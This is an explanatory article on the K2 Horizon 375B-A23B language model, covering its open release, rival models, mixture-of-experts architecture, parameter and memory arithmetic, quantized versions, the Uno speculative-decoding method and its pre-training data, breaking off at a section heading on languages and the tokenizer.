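# K2 Horizon 375B: design, training and benchmark results

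## The model, its maker and the terms needed to follow the evidence

K2 Horizon 375B-A23B is a large language model, a program that reads and produces text. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi developed it and released it on 3 September 2026 as the largest of six models. The "375B" in its name refers to its total of about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and "A23B" refers to the about 23 billion it uses for each token. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word.

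The five smaller models are labelled 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B. In its launch statement, MBZUAI (2026) said the smallest was for watches and glasses, the next two for phones, and the 32B and 36B-A4B for local hosting and in-house servers. It aimed the flagship 375B model at businesses. That model needs a server with several GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. All six have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including for commercial purposes.

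The flagship only loosely fits MBZUAI's description of the six models as a family with one core architecture and one training method. IFM released its technical report, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), after the launch, on 16 November. According to the report, four of the models (3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B) were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and IFM changed the data mix partway through. The flagship also lacks the new attention design that MBZUAI advertised at launch, which only the 36B-A4B has. Findings about the smaller models therefore may not apply to the flagship.

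MBZUAI says IFM was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, is also MBZUAI's president. Its models belong to LLM360, an older project with papers going back to 2023, whose members publish how a model was made along with the model itself. IFM's previous base model in that line, K2-V2, came out in December 2025 with 70 billion parameters. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) gives a scientific reason for this openness, which is that nobody can trace a model's strengths and weaknesses to their origins without the training text. The team suspected, for instance, that reinforcement learning results differ so much between papers because the underlying models were trained on different text, which their makers never disclosed. IFM, the technology group G42 and the chip maker Cerebras then released K2 Think V2, a reasoning system built on K2-V2,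 as Channel Post MEA reported in *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*.

### How developers build a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 250,000 for the flagship), picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. In training, the developer's software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely.

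The first and longest stage is pre-training, which gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. IFM trained the flagship on web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of IFM's pre-training data are synthetic, or written by other models.

Mid-training still teaches the model to predict the next token, but uses less text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the flagship, and the text is more carefully chosen. IFM used this stage to lengthen the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, from 32,000 to 128,000 and then to about 524,000. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* equates that last figure with about 786 A4 pages in 12-point Arial.

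Post-training improves the model's performance on particular kinds of work. IFM first used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. IFM did this separately for five domains (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should), which produced five specialist versions. It then merged their weights, or trained parameters, into one model. A last round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations, addressed the remaining gaps. K2-V2 had only a simple round of fine-tuning after mid-training, so post-training is the most obvious change in IFM's method between the two generations.

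Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can test these checkpoints to see when an ability appeared. The technical report lists 68 checkpoints for the flagship.

The flagship has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them on each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In a dense model such as K2-V2, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token through a few of them. In most of the flagship's layers, the router picks 8 of 192 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. The flagship therefore stores more than five times as many parameters as K2-V2 but uses about a third as many on each token. Comparing two such models requires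 both their total parameters, which largely determine how much memory a model needs, and their active parameters, the ones used for a given token, which largely determine how much computation each token takes.

Much of the evidence on the flagship concerns agentic tasks, which require more than answering a question. The model gets a goal and some tools, such as a command line, a search engine or a company's files, and works through many steps, checking the result of each before taking the next. The full record of an attempt is called a trajectory. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it through the task. An agentic score depends on the harness as well as the model. When IFM tested its merged model, one weakness it found was trouble with unfamiliar harness formats.

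### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The leading commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. The companies keep the weights private, and customers send text to the companies' systems and get text back. Neither company discloses the data and techniques behind its models, as Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a story on K2 Horizon published in The Express Tribune.

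An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, though its maker often keeps back a great deal else. The Chinese lab Z.ai releases GLM 5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, published a document on the training data for its model Inkling, but the blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest in it".

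Under the LLM360 definition, which IFM follows, the developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, checkpoints from every training stage, the pre-training data, the logs and the code. Outsiders can then retrace the model's development. For example, they can search the training text for benchmark questions or resume training from an earlier checkpoint, which they couldn't do with the weights alone.

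For mid-training and post-training, IFM provides pipelines that others can use to regenerate the data, instead of the data files themselves. The data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints were not all available on the first day. IFM promised them for later in the model card, the page that accompanies the weights on the sharing site Hugging Face, while MBZUAI's statement described every model as "released fully open".

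MBZUAI also called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in AI history. It is certainly unusually large. Olmo 3.1, the fully open model that the K2 Team used as a reference point for *K2-V2* nine months earlier, had 32 billion parameters. But the claim depends on how much a developer must publish for a release to count as fully open, and MBZUAI's own institute supplied that definition.

### The models IFM chose for comparison

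At launch, IFM compared the flagship with four open-weight models and three closed ones. The sizes and settings below come from IFM's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Maker | Parameters, total / active | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | IFM | 375B / 23B | Fully open | high |
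| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 428B / 23B | Open-weight | none given |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550B / 55B | Open-weight | none given |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 753B / 40B | Open-weight | max |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975B / 41B | Open-weight | xhigh |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | OpenAI | undisclosed | Closed | max |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | OpenAI | undisclosed | Closed | high |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | undisclosed | Closed | max |

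Among the models of known size, the flagship has the fewest total parameters and ties with MiniMax-M3 for the fewest active parameters. If it only matches the others' performance, it still does so with less memory.

The open-weight rivals in IFM's launch table were recent, though not all were their makers' latest models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.2 on 16 June 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Its files contain 753 billion parameters; the 744 billion that some sources give is Z.ai's headline figure for the GLM-5 family. By 18 August Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, which SemiAnalysis says uses the same base model as GLM 5.2. Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The launch table includes neither GLM-5.3 nor Kimi K3.

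Inkling, from July, had a different purpose from the rest. According to IBM's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*, Thinking Machines Lab pitched it as a model for developers to adapt to their own needs and did not design it to lead every benchmark. It also accepts images and audio, whereas the flagship takes only text. When the flagship beats Inkling on a text benchmark, the comparison therefore covers only part of what Inkling was built to do.

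IFM wrote in the model card that its flagship is "competitive with closed frontier models" on agentic work, but none of the three closed models in the comparison was its maker's best. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes three tiers of GPT 5.6: Sol is the flagship, Terra the "balanced model for everyday work" and Luna the fast, cheap one. They cost $30, $15 and $6 per million output tokens, respectively. The family had been on general sale since July. On 3 September, the day K2 Horizon launched, OpenAI began a phased release of its next generation, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Terra and Luna were therefore the lower two tiers of a range whose top model OpenAI was already starting to replace.

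Claude Sonnet 5 held a similar place at Anthropic, which released it on 30 June and made it the default for free users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* put its performance close to that of Opus 4.8, a larger model, at a lower price. By early September it ranked third of the four models in the line-up shown in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. It was behind Fable 5.1, which was released two days before K2 Horizon at five times Sonnet 5's price, and Opus 5, released in July, and ahead of only Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5.

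"Mid-priced closed models" would have been a fairer label for the group than "closed frontier models". The comparison is still demanding for a university institute and sensible for a customer choosing between them, but matching Sonnet 5 or Terra falls some way short of matching Fable or Astra.

IFM used figures for Luna, OpenAI's cheap model, at the maximum effort setting, but figures for Terra, its mid-range model, only at high. This narrows the gap between the two and could reverse it on some tests. Effort labels also mean different things at different companies. IFM recommends "high" for every use of its flagship, and all the flagship's reported results use that setting.

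### Who produced the evidence

Most of what is known about the flagship comes from IFM, and some of it is much easier for outsiders to check than the rest. The architecture is the easiest, because anyone can download the weights and count the parameters. IFM has also posted logs from eight of the flagship's training runs, so readers can inspect the curves. The small experiments that guided the training recipe are harder to check, because doing so properly would mean running them again. IFM also ran the behavioural studies in the technical report, including safety tests and an audit of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the checking program without doing the task.

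The model card reports launch results on 18 benchmarks, ten of which follow the categories of the Intelligence Index, a composite score that Artificial Analysis computes for hundreds of models. For rival models, IFM used Artificial Analysis's scores where they existed and otherwise ran the models in its own harness. It names no outside source for the flagship's scores, so all of those are best read as IFM's own measurements. The rival scores from IFM's harness are the least reliable in the table, because a developer knows which settings suit its own model and has little reason to look for those that suit a competitor's. Artificial Analysis has also tested the flagship, and its results are the main independent check on IFM's figures.

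## Published design: architecture, memory needs and speed

The flagship is a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and nearly all of its parts are standard. IFM's technical report, *K2-Horizon*, gives its dimensions in enough detail to calculate the model's size and memory needs. The table also covers the 36B-A4B, the only model with IFM's new attention design, MoVA.

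| | Flagship (375B-A23B) | 36B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 48 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 6,144 | 2,560 |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 48 / 8 | 32 / 8 |
| Numbers per head | 128 | 128 |
| Numbers per head with rotary encoding | 64 | 128 |
| Dense feed-forward layers | first 3, inner width 16,384 | first 3, inner width 6,144 |
| Routed experts in each later layer | 192, of which 8 run | 100, of which 8 run |
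| Shared experts in each later layer | 1 | 1 |
| Inner width of an expert | 1,792 | 768 |
| Value experts (MoVA) | none | 64, of which 4 run |
| Softplus attention gate | no | yes |
| Normalization groups | 1 | 2 |
| Vocabulary | 250,624 | 250,624 |
| Context window | 524,288 tokens | 524,288 tokens |

### One token's path through the model

The model first looks up the token in a table, the input embedding, which holds a vector of 6,144 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The token's vector then goes through 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the token alone. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it.

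In the attention part, the model multiplies the vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more weight its value gets in the result:

attention(q) = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √128) V

Here K and V hold the keys and values of the tokens so far, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The flagship runs this calculation in parallel in 48 query heads of 128 numbers each. It has only eight sets of keys and values, so six query heads share each set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory. The model must keep the keys and values of every earlier token while it generates text, and 48 separate sets would take up six times as much memory.

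The formula above ignores the order of the earlier tokens. Rotary position encoding adds this information by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the rotations' effect on the match depends only on the difference m − n. The flagship rotates 64 of the 128 numbers in each head and leaves the other 64 unchanged, so half of each comparison does not depend on distance. The five smaller models rotate every number. IFM slowed the rotation in steps as it lengthened the context window during mid-training.

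The feed-forward part of the first three layers is an ordinary dense network. It expands the vector from 6,144 numbers to 16,384 and shrinks it back, using three matrices in a design known as SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative inputs, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, so one expanded copy of the vector controls how much each number in the other is scaled.

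In the remaining 58 layers, the 192 routed experts and the one that every token uses, called the shared expert, take the place of the dense network. Each is a SwiGLU network with an inner width of only 1,792. The router holds one learned vector for each routed expert. It scores the experts by how well their vectors match the token's, keeps the eight with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights p. The layer then adds up the weighted outputs, along with that of the shared expert:

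MoE(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x) + E_shared(x), summed over the eight chosen experts

The router makes a new choice of eight experts out of 192 for every token in every layer, with about 40 trillion possible combinations each time. IFM took the arrangement of many small routed experts plus a shared one from DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design by the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

The nine experts that run have a combined inner width of 16,128, almost the same as the dense layers' 16,384. A token therefore gets about as much feed-forward computation in a mixture layer as in a dense one, although the mixture layer has 21 times as many parameters.

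After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives 250,624 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

### Counting the parameters

Published parameter counts for the same flagship model range from 375 billion to 379 billion in total, and from 23 billion to almost 27 billion active.

Each expert has three matrices of 6,144 by 1,792, or 3 × 6,144 × 1,792 = 33.03 million parameters. A dense feed-forward network has 3 × 6,144 × 16,384 = 302 million. In attention, the query and output matrices are each 6,144 by 6,144, while the key and value matrices are each 6,144 by 1,024 because there are only eight key heads and eight value heads. These four matrices have 88.1 million parameters per layer. A router has 6,144 × 192 = 1.18 million.

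| Component | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 61 layers | 5.37B | 5.37B |
| Dense feed-forward networks, 3 layers | 0.91B | 0.91B |
| Routed experts, 58 layers | 367.82B (192 per layer) | 15.33B (8 per layer) |
| Shared experts, 58 layers | 1.92B | 1.92B |
| Routers, 58 layers | 0.07B | 0.07B |
| **Total without embeddings** | **376.09B** | **23.59B** |
| Input embedding and output matrix | 3.08B | 3.08B |
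| **Total with embeddings** | **379.17B** | **26.67B** |

The rows are rounded, so they may not add up exactly. The totals match those in *K2-Horizon* to the third decimal place once the small normalization parameters are included. IFM treats "375B" and "A23B" as nominal size classes and bases its active count on the total without embeddings. The higher pair appears in *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B*, the instructions for running the flagship published by vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The same difference in counting explains why vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-36B* gives 5.95 billion active parameters for a model with "A4B" in its name.

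Neither active count is quite right for estimating speed, because the model multiplies by the whole output matrix for each new token but looks up only one row of the input embedding. Including the output matrix but not the input embedding gives about 25.1 billion parameters per token, which agrees with IFM's figure for how much data the flagship reads at each step.

Excluding embeddings, the routed experts make up 97% of the model's stored parameters but 65% of those active for each token. Attention accounts for about 1% of stored parameters and 23% of active ones.

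### MoVA and the softplus gate: features of the 36B-A4B

Mixture-of-value attention (MoVA), which MBZUAI advertised at launch, applies the idea of experts to attention. The term is part of the 36B-A4B's full name on its model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*. Normally a single matrix in each layer produces the values. The 36B-A4B instead has 64 value experts, and a router picks four for each token. The model passes each expert's result through SiLU and then mixes the four. IFM added SiLU because each value expert is only a matrix multiplication, and a weighted sum of four of those amounts to multiplying by one blended matrix. The model stores only the final mixture, so MoVA takes up no extra memory for earlier tokens.

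The 36B-A4B also has a gate that multiplies the output of attention, number by number. Many gates of this kind use the sigmoid function, which stays between 0 and 1 and so can only shrink the output. IFM used softplus:

softplus(x; β) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

Softplus is always positive and has no upper limit, so the gate can amplify values as well as shrink them. With β set to log 2, softplus equals 1 when x is 0, so the gate has almost no effect at the start of training. The model then learns where to raise or lower it.

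The parameter count confirms that the flagship has neither feature, since its total adds up without them. Using 64 value matrices per layer instead of one would add about 24 billion parameters, and a full-width gate would add 2.3 billion.

IFM's evidence for MoVA is that the 36B-A4B scores nearly as well as the dense 32B. At the end of pre-training, the 36B-A4B trailed by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard benchmarks, with about a seventh of the active parameters. This is a good result for the model as a whole, but it also differs from the 32B in its mixture-of-experts layers and its gate, so the comparison can't show how much MoVA contributed.

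Normalization is a less obvious case. Every layer of the flagship rescales its vectors with RMSNorm, which divides each number by the root mean square of them all:

yⱼ = xⱼ / √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² )

where d is the vector's width. No result can exceed √d, but that limit rises as models get wider, and IFM was concerned that a single very large number could destabilize training. Its grouped RMSNorm splits the vector into groups and rescales each one separately. In the 32B, with four groups of 1,280 numbers, the limit falls from about 72 to 36.

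*K2-Horizon* describes grouped RMSNorm in its list of contributions as used "across the family", but its configuration table gives the flagship one group, which is ordinary RMSNorm. The flagship is the widest of the six models, so it has the loosest limit, about 78, and it does not use grouping to tighten that limit.

### How much memory the model needs

IFM distributes the flagship's weights in BF16, which takes two bytes per parameter, so the full model occupies 379.17 billion × 2 bytes, or 758 GB. IFM also gives this as 706.3 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). Each token uses only a small part of the model, but all of it has to be in memory because the router may select any expert for the next token.

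The model also needs room for the keys and values of earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache. For each token, the flagship stores a key and a value for eight heads of 128 numbers in each of 61 layers:

2 × 8 × 128 × 61 × 2 bytes = 249,856 bytes

That is about 0.25 MB per token, or 131 GB for a single conversation that fills the 524,288-token window.

IFM's reference machine has eight NVIDIA H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. Loading the weights leaves 370 GB, enough in theory for two conversations of maximum length. The *K2-Horizon* guide for SGLang, another program for serving language models, confirms that the model fits on this machine. The BF16 flagship was launched twice independently on one such machine, and each time it completed a speed test and all 1,319 questions of a mathematics benchmark.

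Less than 370 GB is available in practice, because the serving software also needs working memory. In one of IFM's later speed tests, 64 requests of about 20,000 tokens each did not fit in memory at once, and the machine handled about 51 at a time on average. At full length, those 51 would take up roughly 260 GB. The test also had an add-on loaded, so the plain model would have somewhat more room.

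The launch command on vLLM's page for the flagship limits each request to 131,072 tokens, a quarter of the maximum. A request of that length needs 33 GB of cache, so several can run at once. A customer who wants the full 524,288 tokens must change the setting, and the machine will then serve far fewer people at a time.

### Eight-bit and four-bit versions

IFM also released the flagship in two lower-precision formats to reduce the memory it needs. Both store the routed experts less precisely and leave everything else in BF16.

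| Version | Size of weights | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 758 GB | 91.7% |
| FP8 | 391 GB | 91.8% |
| NVFP4 | 230 GB | 91.2% |

FP8 uses eight bits per weight, plus a scaling factor for every block of 128 by 128 weights. NVFP4, a format for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, uses four bits per weight plus a scaling factor for every 16 weights, or about 4.5 bits per weight in total.

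Converting only the routed experts to FP8 saves nearly as much memory as converting the whole model, because they make up 97% of it. This left the average score on three benchmarks unchanged. IFM also tried converting attention and the dense layers, which saved another 6 GiB but lowered that average by 0.88 points.

The FP8 version would fit on four H200 chips with about 173 GB to spare, but it restricts how the work can be divided. Serving software often cuts every matrix into equal slices, one per chip. Splitting an expert's inner width this way gives slices of 224 on eight chips or 448 on four, and neither is a whole number of 128-wide blocks. IFM therefore requires expert parallelism, in which each chip holds complete experts. With eight chips, each holds 24 of the 192 experts in each layer.

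The four-bit version uses the NVFP4 format, which also rounds activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. Developers set the scales for this rounding in advance by running sample text through the model to estimate how large the activations get. In a mixture-of-experts model, normal routing might send very little of that text to a seldom-used expert. The estimate could then miss that expert's largest inputs, and the format would cut them off during real use. IFM therefore sent every sample token through every expert. This can make the scales larger than necessary, which rounds small numbers more coarsely, but IFM judged that less harmful than cutting off large inputs.

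Rounding the activations to four bits lowered the three-benchmark average by 0.74 points. When IFM kept the weights at four bits, the average fell by 0.07 points with eight-bit activations and rose by 0.75 points with 16-bit activations. IFM concluded that activation rounding caused the loss, but still released the version with four-bit activations because Blackwell chips can do fast four-bit arithmetic only when both weights and activations are in that format. All these figures come from single runs, however, and less precise weights are unlikely to have improved the model by 0.75 points, so that gain looks like noise. The 0.74-point loss may be partly noise too.

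In these tests, both versions held up on short questions in mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. IFM published no agentic scores for the flagship in either format, although agentic work is its main selling point and small errors have more chances to build up over a long task. IFM also warns that short tests do not establish accuracy near the context limit. The smaller versions do not reduce the key-value cache, which stays at 0.25 MB per token, but IFM is working on a way to compress it.

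### What limits the speed

When a model serves one user, the chips usually spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating with it, so the amount of data read per token is a rough guide to speed. The flagship stores almost 11 times as many parameters as the dense 32B, but in BF16 it reads about 50 GB of weights for each new token, compared with 67 GB for the 32B.

This advantage shrinks as the text gets longer, because the model also has to read the key-value cache for every new token. At about 201,000 tokens, the flagship reads as much cache as weights. At the full 524,288 tokens, it reads 131 GB of cache and 50 GB of weights, 3.6 times as much as at the start. IFM's measurements in *K2-Horizon* also show all six models slowing down substantially as the context grows.

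The advantage also shrinks with more users. Different requests use different experts, so a machine that generates 64 tokens at once has to read many more of them, while a dense model reads the same weights regardless of how many requests it processes together. If the router spread its choices evenly and independently, 64 tokens would use about 179 of the 192 experts in each layer.

Artificial Analysis describes the flagship as notably fast. When customers use it through a hosting company, its speed will depend on the host's chips as well as on the model. The hosts MBZUAI named at launch include Cerebras, which makes its own chips.

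### Uno: drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally runs all its layers once for each token it produces. Much of each run is spent fetching weights, so checking several tokens in one run can take little longer than producing one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps the ones it accepts. vLLM (2026) tested five drafting methods on AMD chips and found that the speedup varied with the method, the model, the type of work and the share of drafts accepted.

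IFM's version, Uno, does not use the separate small model. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each layer has two sets of weights. The ordinary weights determine the model's output, while a much smaller set, called diffusion weights, is used only for drafting.

The diffusion weights are LoRA adapters, pairs of narrow matrices whose product is added to an existing matrix:

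W = W_base + (α/r) U D

The rank r sets how narrow the adapter's matrices are, and α scales their effect. IFM used a rank of 128 for its 7B model, so the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 6% of that matrix's size. Drafting uses W, checking uses W_base alone, and both share a key-value cache. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* contains only the adapter, so anyone who already has the 7B model can add Uno without replacing it.

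**Training the adapter.** The name "diffusion" comes from models that learn to turn noise back into data. In Uno, the noise is a block of random tokens placed after some real text. IFM freezes the ordinary weights and trains only the adapter. Given the text and the block, the adapter learns to predict in one step what the ordinary model would have written in the block's place, one token at a time. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities.

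The training loss has two terms. The first is the usual distillation loss, which measures the gap between the adapter's probabilities and the ordinary model's. The second is total variation, the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. This matters because a drafted token's chance of acceptance equals 1 minus the total variation. IFM gave the second term 100 times the weight of the first. For the 7B model, training used 7 billion tokens and took about 60 hours on 64 H200 chips.

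**Drafting and checking.** To draft a block of B tokens, the model adds B − 1 random tokens to the last accepted one and runs once. The ordinary weights produce the first drafted token, which is always accepted, and the adapter produces the rest. The model then runs again with only the ordinary weights to check the block from left to right.

Suppose the adapter gives a drafted token x probability q(x) and the ordinary model gives it p(x). The sampler accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the adapter gave less probability than the ordinary model did, in proportion to the difference p − q.

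A small example shows why this leaves the model's output unchanged. Say the adapter gives "the" a 60% chance and "a" 40%, while the ordinary model gives each 50%. The sampler accepts "the" five times out of six and "a" every time, so accepted drafts produce "the" in 60% × 5/6 = 50% of cases and "a" in 40%. In the remaining 10%, the sampler rejects "the" and replaces it with "a", the only token with a shortfall, which brings "a" to 50% as well. In general, if the ordinary model gives a token probability p and the adapter gives it q, accepted drafts contribute min(p, q) and replacements contribute the rest of p.

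A bad draft therefore slows generation but does not change the probability of any output. Each cycle takes two runs and yields between 2 and B + 1 tokens, so the model averages at least one token per run, the rate it would have without Uno. But each run can take longer because it handles several tokens.

IFM uses two samplers. One is for busy machines, whose chips have little spare computing power, and it drafts a single sequence of four tokens. The other is for serving one user, which leaves more computing power free. It drafts up to 16 positions, keeps the 32 most probable partial continuations and checks them together as a tree.

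### How much faster Uno makes the models

*K2-Horizon* reports Uno measurements only for the 0.9B and 7B models. On one H200 chip, the 7B ran about 2.2 times as fast with Uno when serving one request and 1.5 times as fast with 64. The 0.9B ran about 1.2 times as fast in both cases. IFM measured the average number of drafted tokens the models accept on its benchmarks, then timed the models on random input with acceptance fixed at that average. This prevents short answers from making a model look fast, but the speed-ups are not timings of real answers.

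Figures for the flagship came three weeks after the technical report, when IFM released Uno-Plus on 6 December 2026. Uno-Plus is a revised adapter with an added small module that adjusts each drafted token to the ones before it. Local Model Watch's *「K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル* (2026), a page on a Japanese site that follows open-weight models, reproduces IFM's measurements on eight H200 chips.

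| Requests at once | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five common benchmarks, best setting | 1.68× | 1.30× | 1.42× | 1.42× | 1.35× |
| SPEED-Bench, 1,000-token input | 1.35× | 1.04× | 1.20× | 1.17× | 1.15× |
| SPEED-Bench, 16,000-token input | 1.43× | 1.09× | 1.24× | 1.22× | 1.19× |

The top row combines mathematics, coding and chat questions, and uses the fastest draft setting at each load. The SPEED-Bench rows use a fixed block size of eight and a requested output length of 4,096 tokens, so they are probably the better guide for a customer who keeps one setting. In these rows, Uno-Plus makes almost no difference at eight simultaneous requests.

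The flagship gains less speed than the 7B, even though it accepts 4.87 tokens per cycle with a block size of eight. A cycle consists of two runs, but the overall speed-up of 1.68 times implies that it takes about as long as 2.9 ordinary steps. The mixture-of-experts design is a likely cause. A dense model such as the 7B reads the same weights whether it checks one token or eight, while the flagship uses eight routed experts per layer for one token and may need up to 64 for eight tokens. The extra module in Uno-Plus also adds some time.

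The basic method also works outside IFM. *PLaMo 3 0.8B Translateを超高速化した話* (taiga905, 2026), a post on a Japanese student club's blog, describes building a similar system that ran a small translation model about 1.75 times as fast as vLLM did. That figure includes separate improvements to the low-level code, so Uno's share of the speedup is unclear.

None of these results reaches the "roughly 3X" speed-up that MBZUAI advertised for K2 Horizon at launch. That number may come from the paper by Sahoo and colleagues, which appeared the same month and reports speed-ups of "up to 3×" over the base model. By November, IFM was claiming "up to 2.2×" for the K2 Horizon models, which is the 7B's result with a single request. The November list of released files included no Uno adapter for the flagship, and the flagship's best published speed-up since then is 1.68×.

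## Published data record: what the model read in pre-training

IFM drew the flagship's pre-training text from seven categories. It started from a "web-heavy" mix, which it chose over two others after predicting the scores of large models trained on each. *K2-Horizon* gives the shares of that mix.

| Category | Share of tokens | At 15.1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, including rewrites and question-and-answer text based on it | 36.8% | 5.6T |
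| Generated "behaviour" texts, such as plans and arguments | 16.4% | 2.5T |
| Source code | 13.4% | 2.0T |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7% | 1.9T |
| Code reasoning (generated programming tasks and solutions) | 11.6% | 1.8T |
| Multilingual text | 5.0% | 0.8T |
| Instruction data | 4.1% | 0.6T |

The right-hand column gives only a sense of scale, because IFM adjusted the mix before training. For the four models that share a 22-trillion-token corpus, IFM cut web text by about four percentage points, to about 33%, and raised multilingual text to roughly 7% and mathematical text to nearly 15%.

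The flagship reached a similar balance in two phases. Its training began before IFM had finished all its data pipelines, so the first 7.05 trillion tokens came from an initial mix and the other 8.05 trillion from an updated one. The updated mix had more web text and shifted some weight from source code to code reasoning. IFM chose it so that the two phases together would match the mix of the other four models. IFM charts the categories only for the second phase, so the flagship's overall shares are known only as a target.

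### Web text and public datasets

The natural data builds on TxT360, the corpus IFM used for K2-V2. Most of TxT360 comes from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *K2-V2*, cleaning reduced these to about 6.4 billion documents and 3.5 trillion words. For K2 Horizon, IFM added two more web collections, ClueWeb and HPLT, and cleaned them with the same steps, including identifying the language, blocking unwanted web addresses, and removing junk lines and personal information.

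IFM then removed duplicates across all its sources, so that a text would repeat in training only if IFM chose to repeat it. When the same document appeared in two sources, IFM kept the copy from the source higher on a priority list, which starts with the mathematics collection MegaMath and Wikipedia and ends with the general web crawls.

IFM then scored 7.75 billion web documents, containing 6.75 trillion tokens, using three classifiers, which are small programs that estimate how useful or educational a page is. It sorted each score into one of 20 buckets and used the highest of the three to set the document's tier.

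| Tier | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| High | 980B | 947M |
| Medium-high | 915B | 771M |
| Medium | 3,278B | 3,323M |
| Medium-low | 1,141B | 1,699M |
| Low | 440B | 1,011M |

The training subsets came from the top two tiers, about 1.9 trillion tokens or 28% of the total. Using the highest score is lenient, since a page passes even if only one of the three classifiers scores it highly. This keeps more varied text, but it also lets in pages that any one classifier mistakenly scored too high.

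IFM appended one to five questions to every top-tier page of more than 300 words. The questions are about the page's text, such as how often the letter "g" occurs or which words appear exactly three times. A program computed the answers, which IFM describes as exact by construction. That is true of letter counts, but some questions ask for the most frequent people or places, and the program finds those with a small statistical tagger that can mislabel names.

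The web category also includes text generated by language models. IFM took about 5.6 trillion tokens of web data from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC datasets, and about three quarters of that is synthetic, consisting of rephrased pages, translations into English, and question-and-answer pairs. These figures describe the data available, and IFM doesn't say how much of each part it used. If it sampled in proportion to the amounts available, more than half of the web tokens used in training came from a language model.

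The data labeled as source code fits its label more closely. Its largest source is RefineCode, with about 1.8 trillion tokens of real code. IFM had already used RefineCode for K2-V2. NVIDIA's synthetic code makes up a little under a quarter of the stock.

This breaks with IFM's previous policy. For K2-V2, IFM described itself as conservative about synthetic data in pre-training and preferred natural text, although it included about 950 billion words of question-and-answer text generated by the small model Mistral-7B. Other developers still avoid synthetic text at this stage. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, used no text generated by language models, and tried to remove such text from the data it collected.

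### Seventeen languages and the tokenizer

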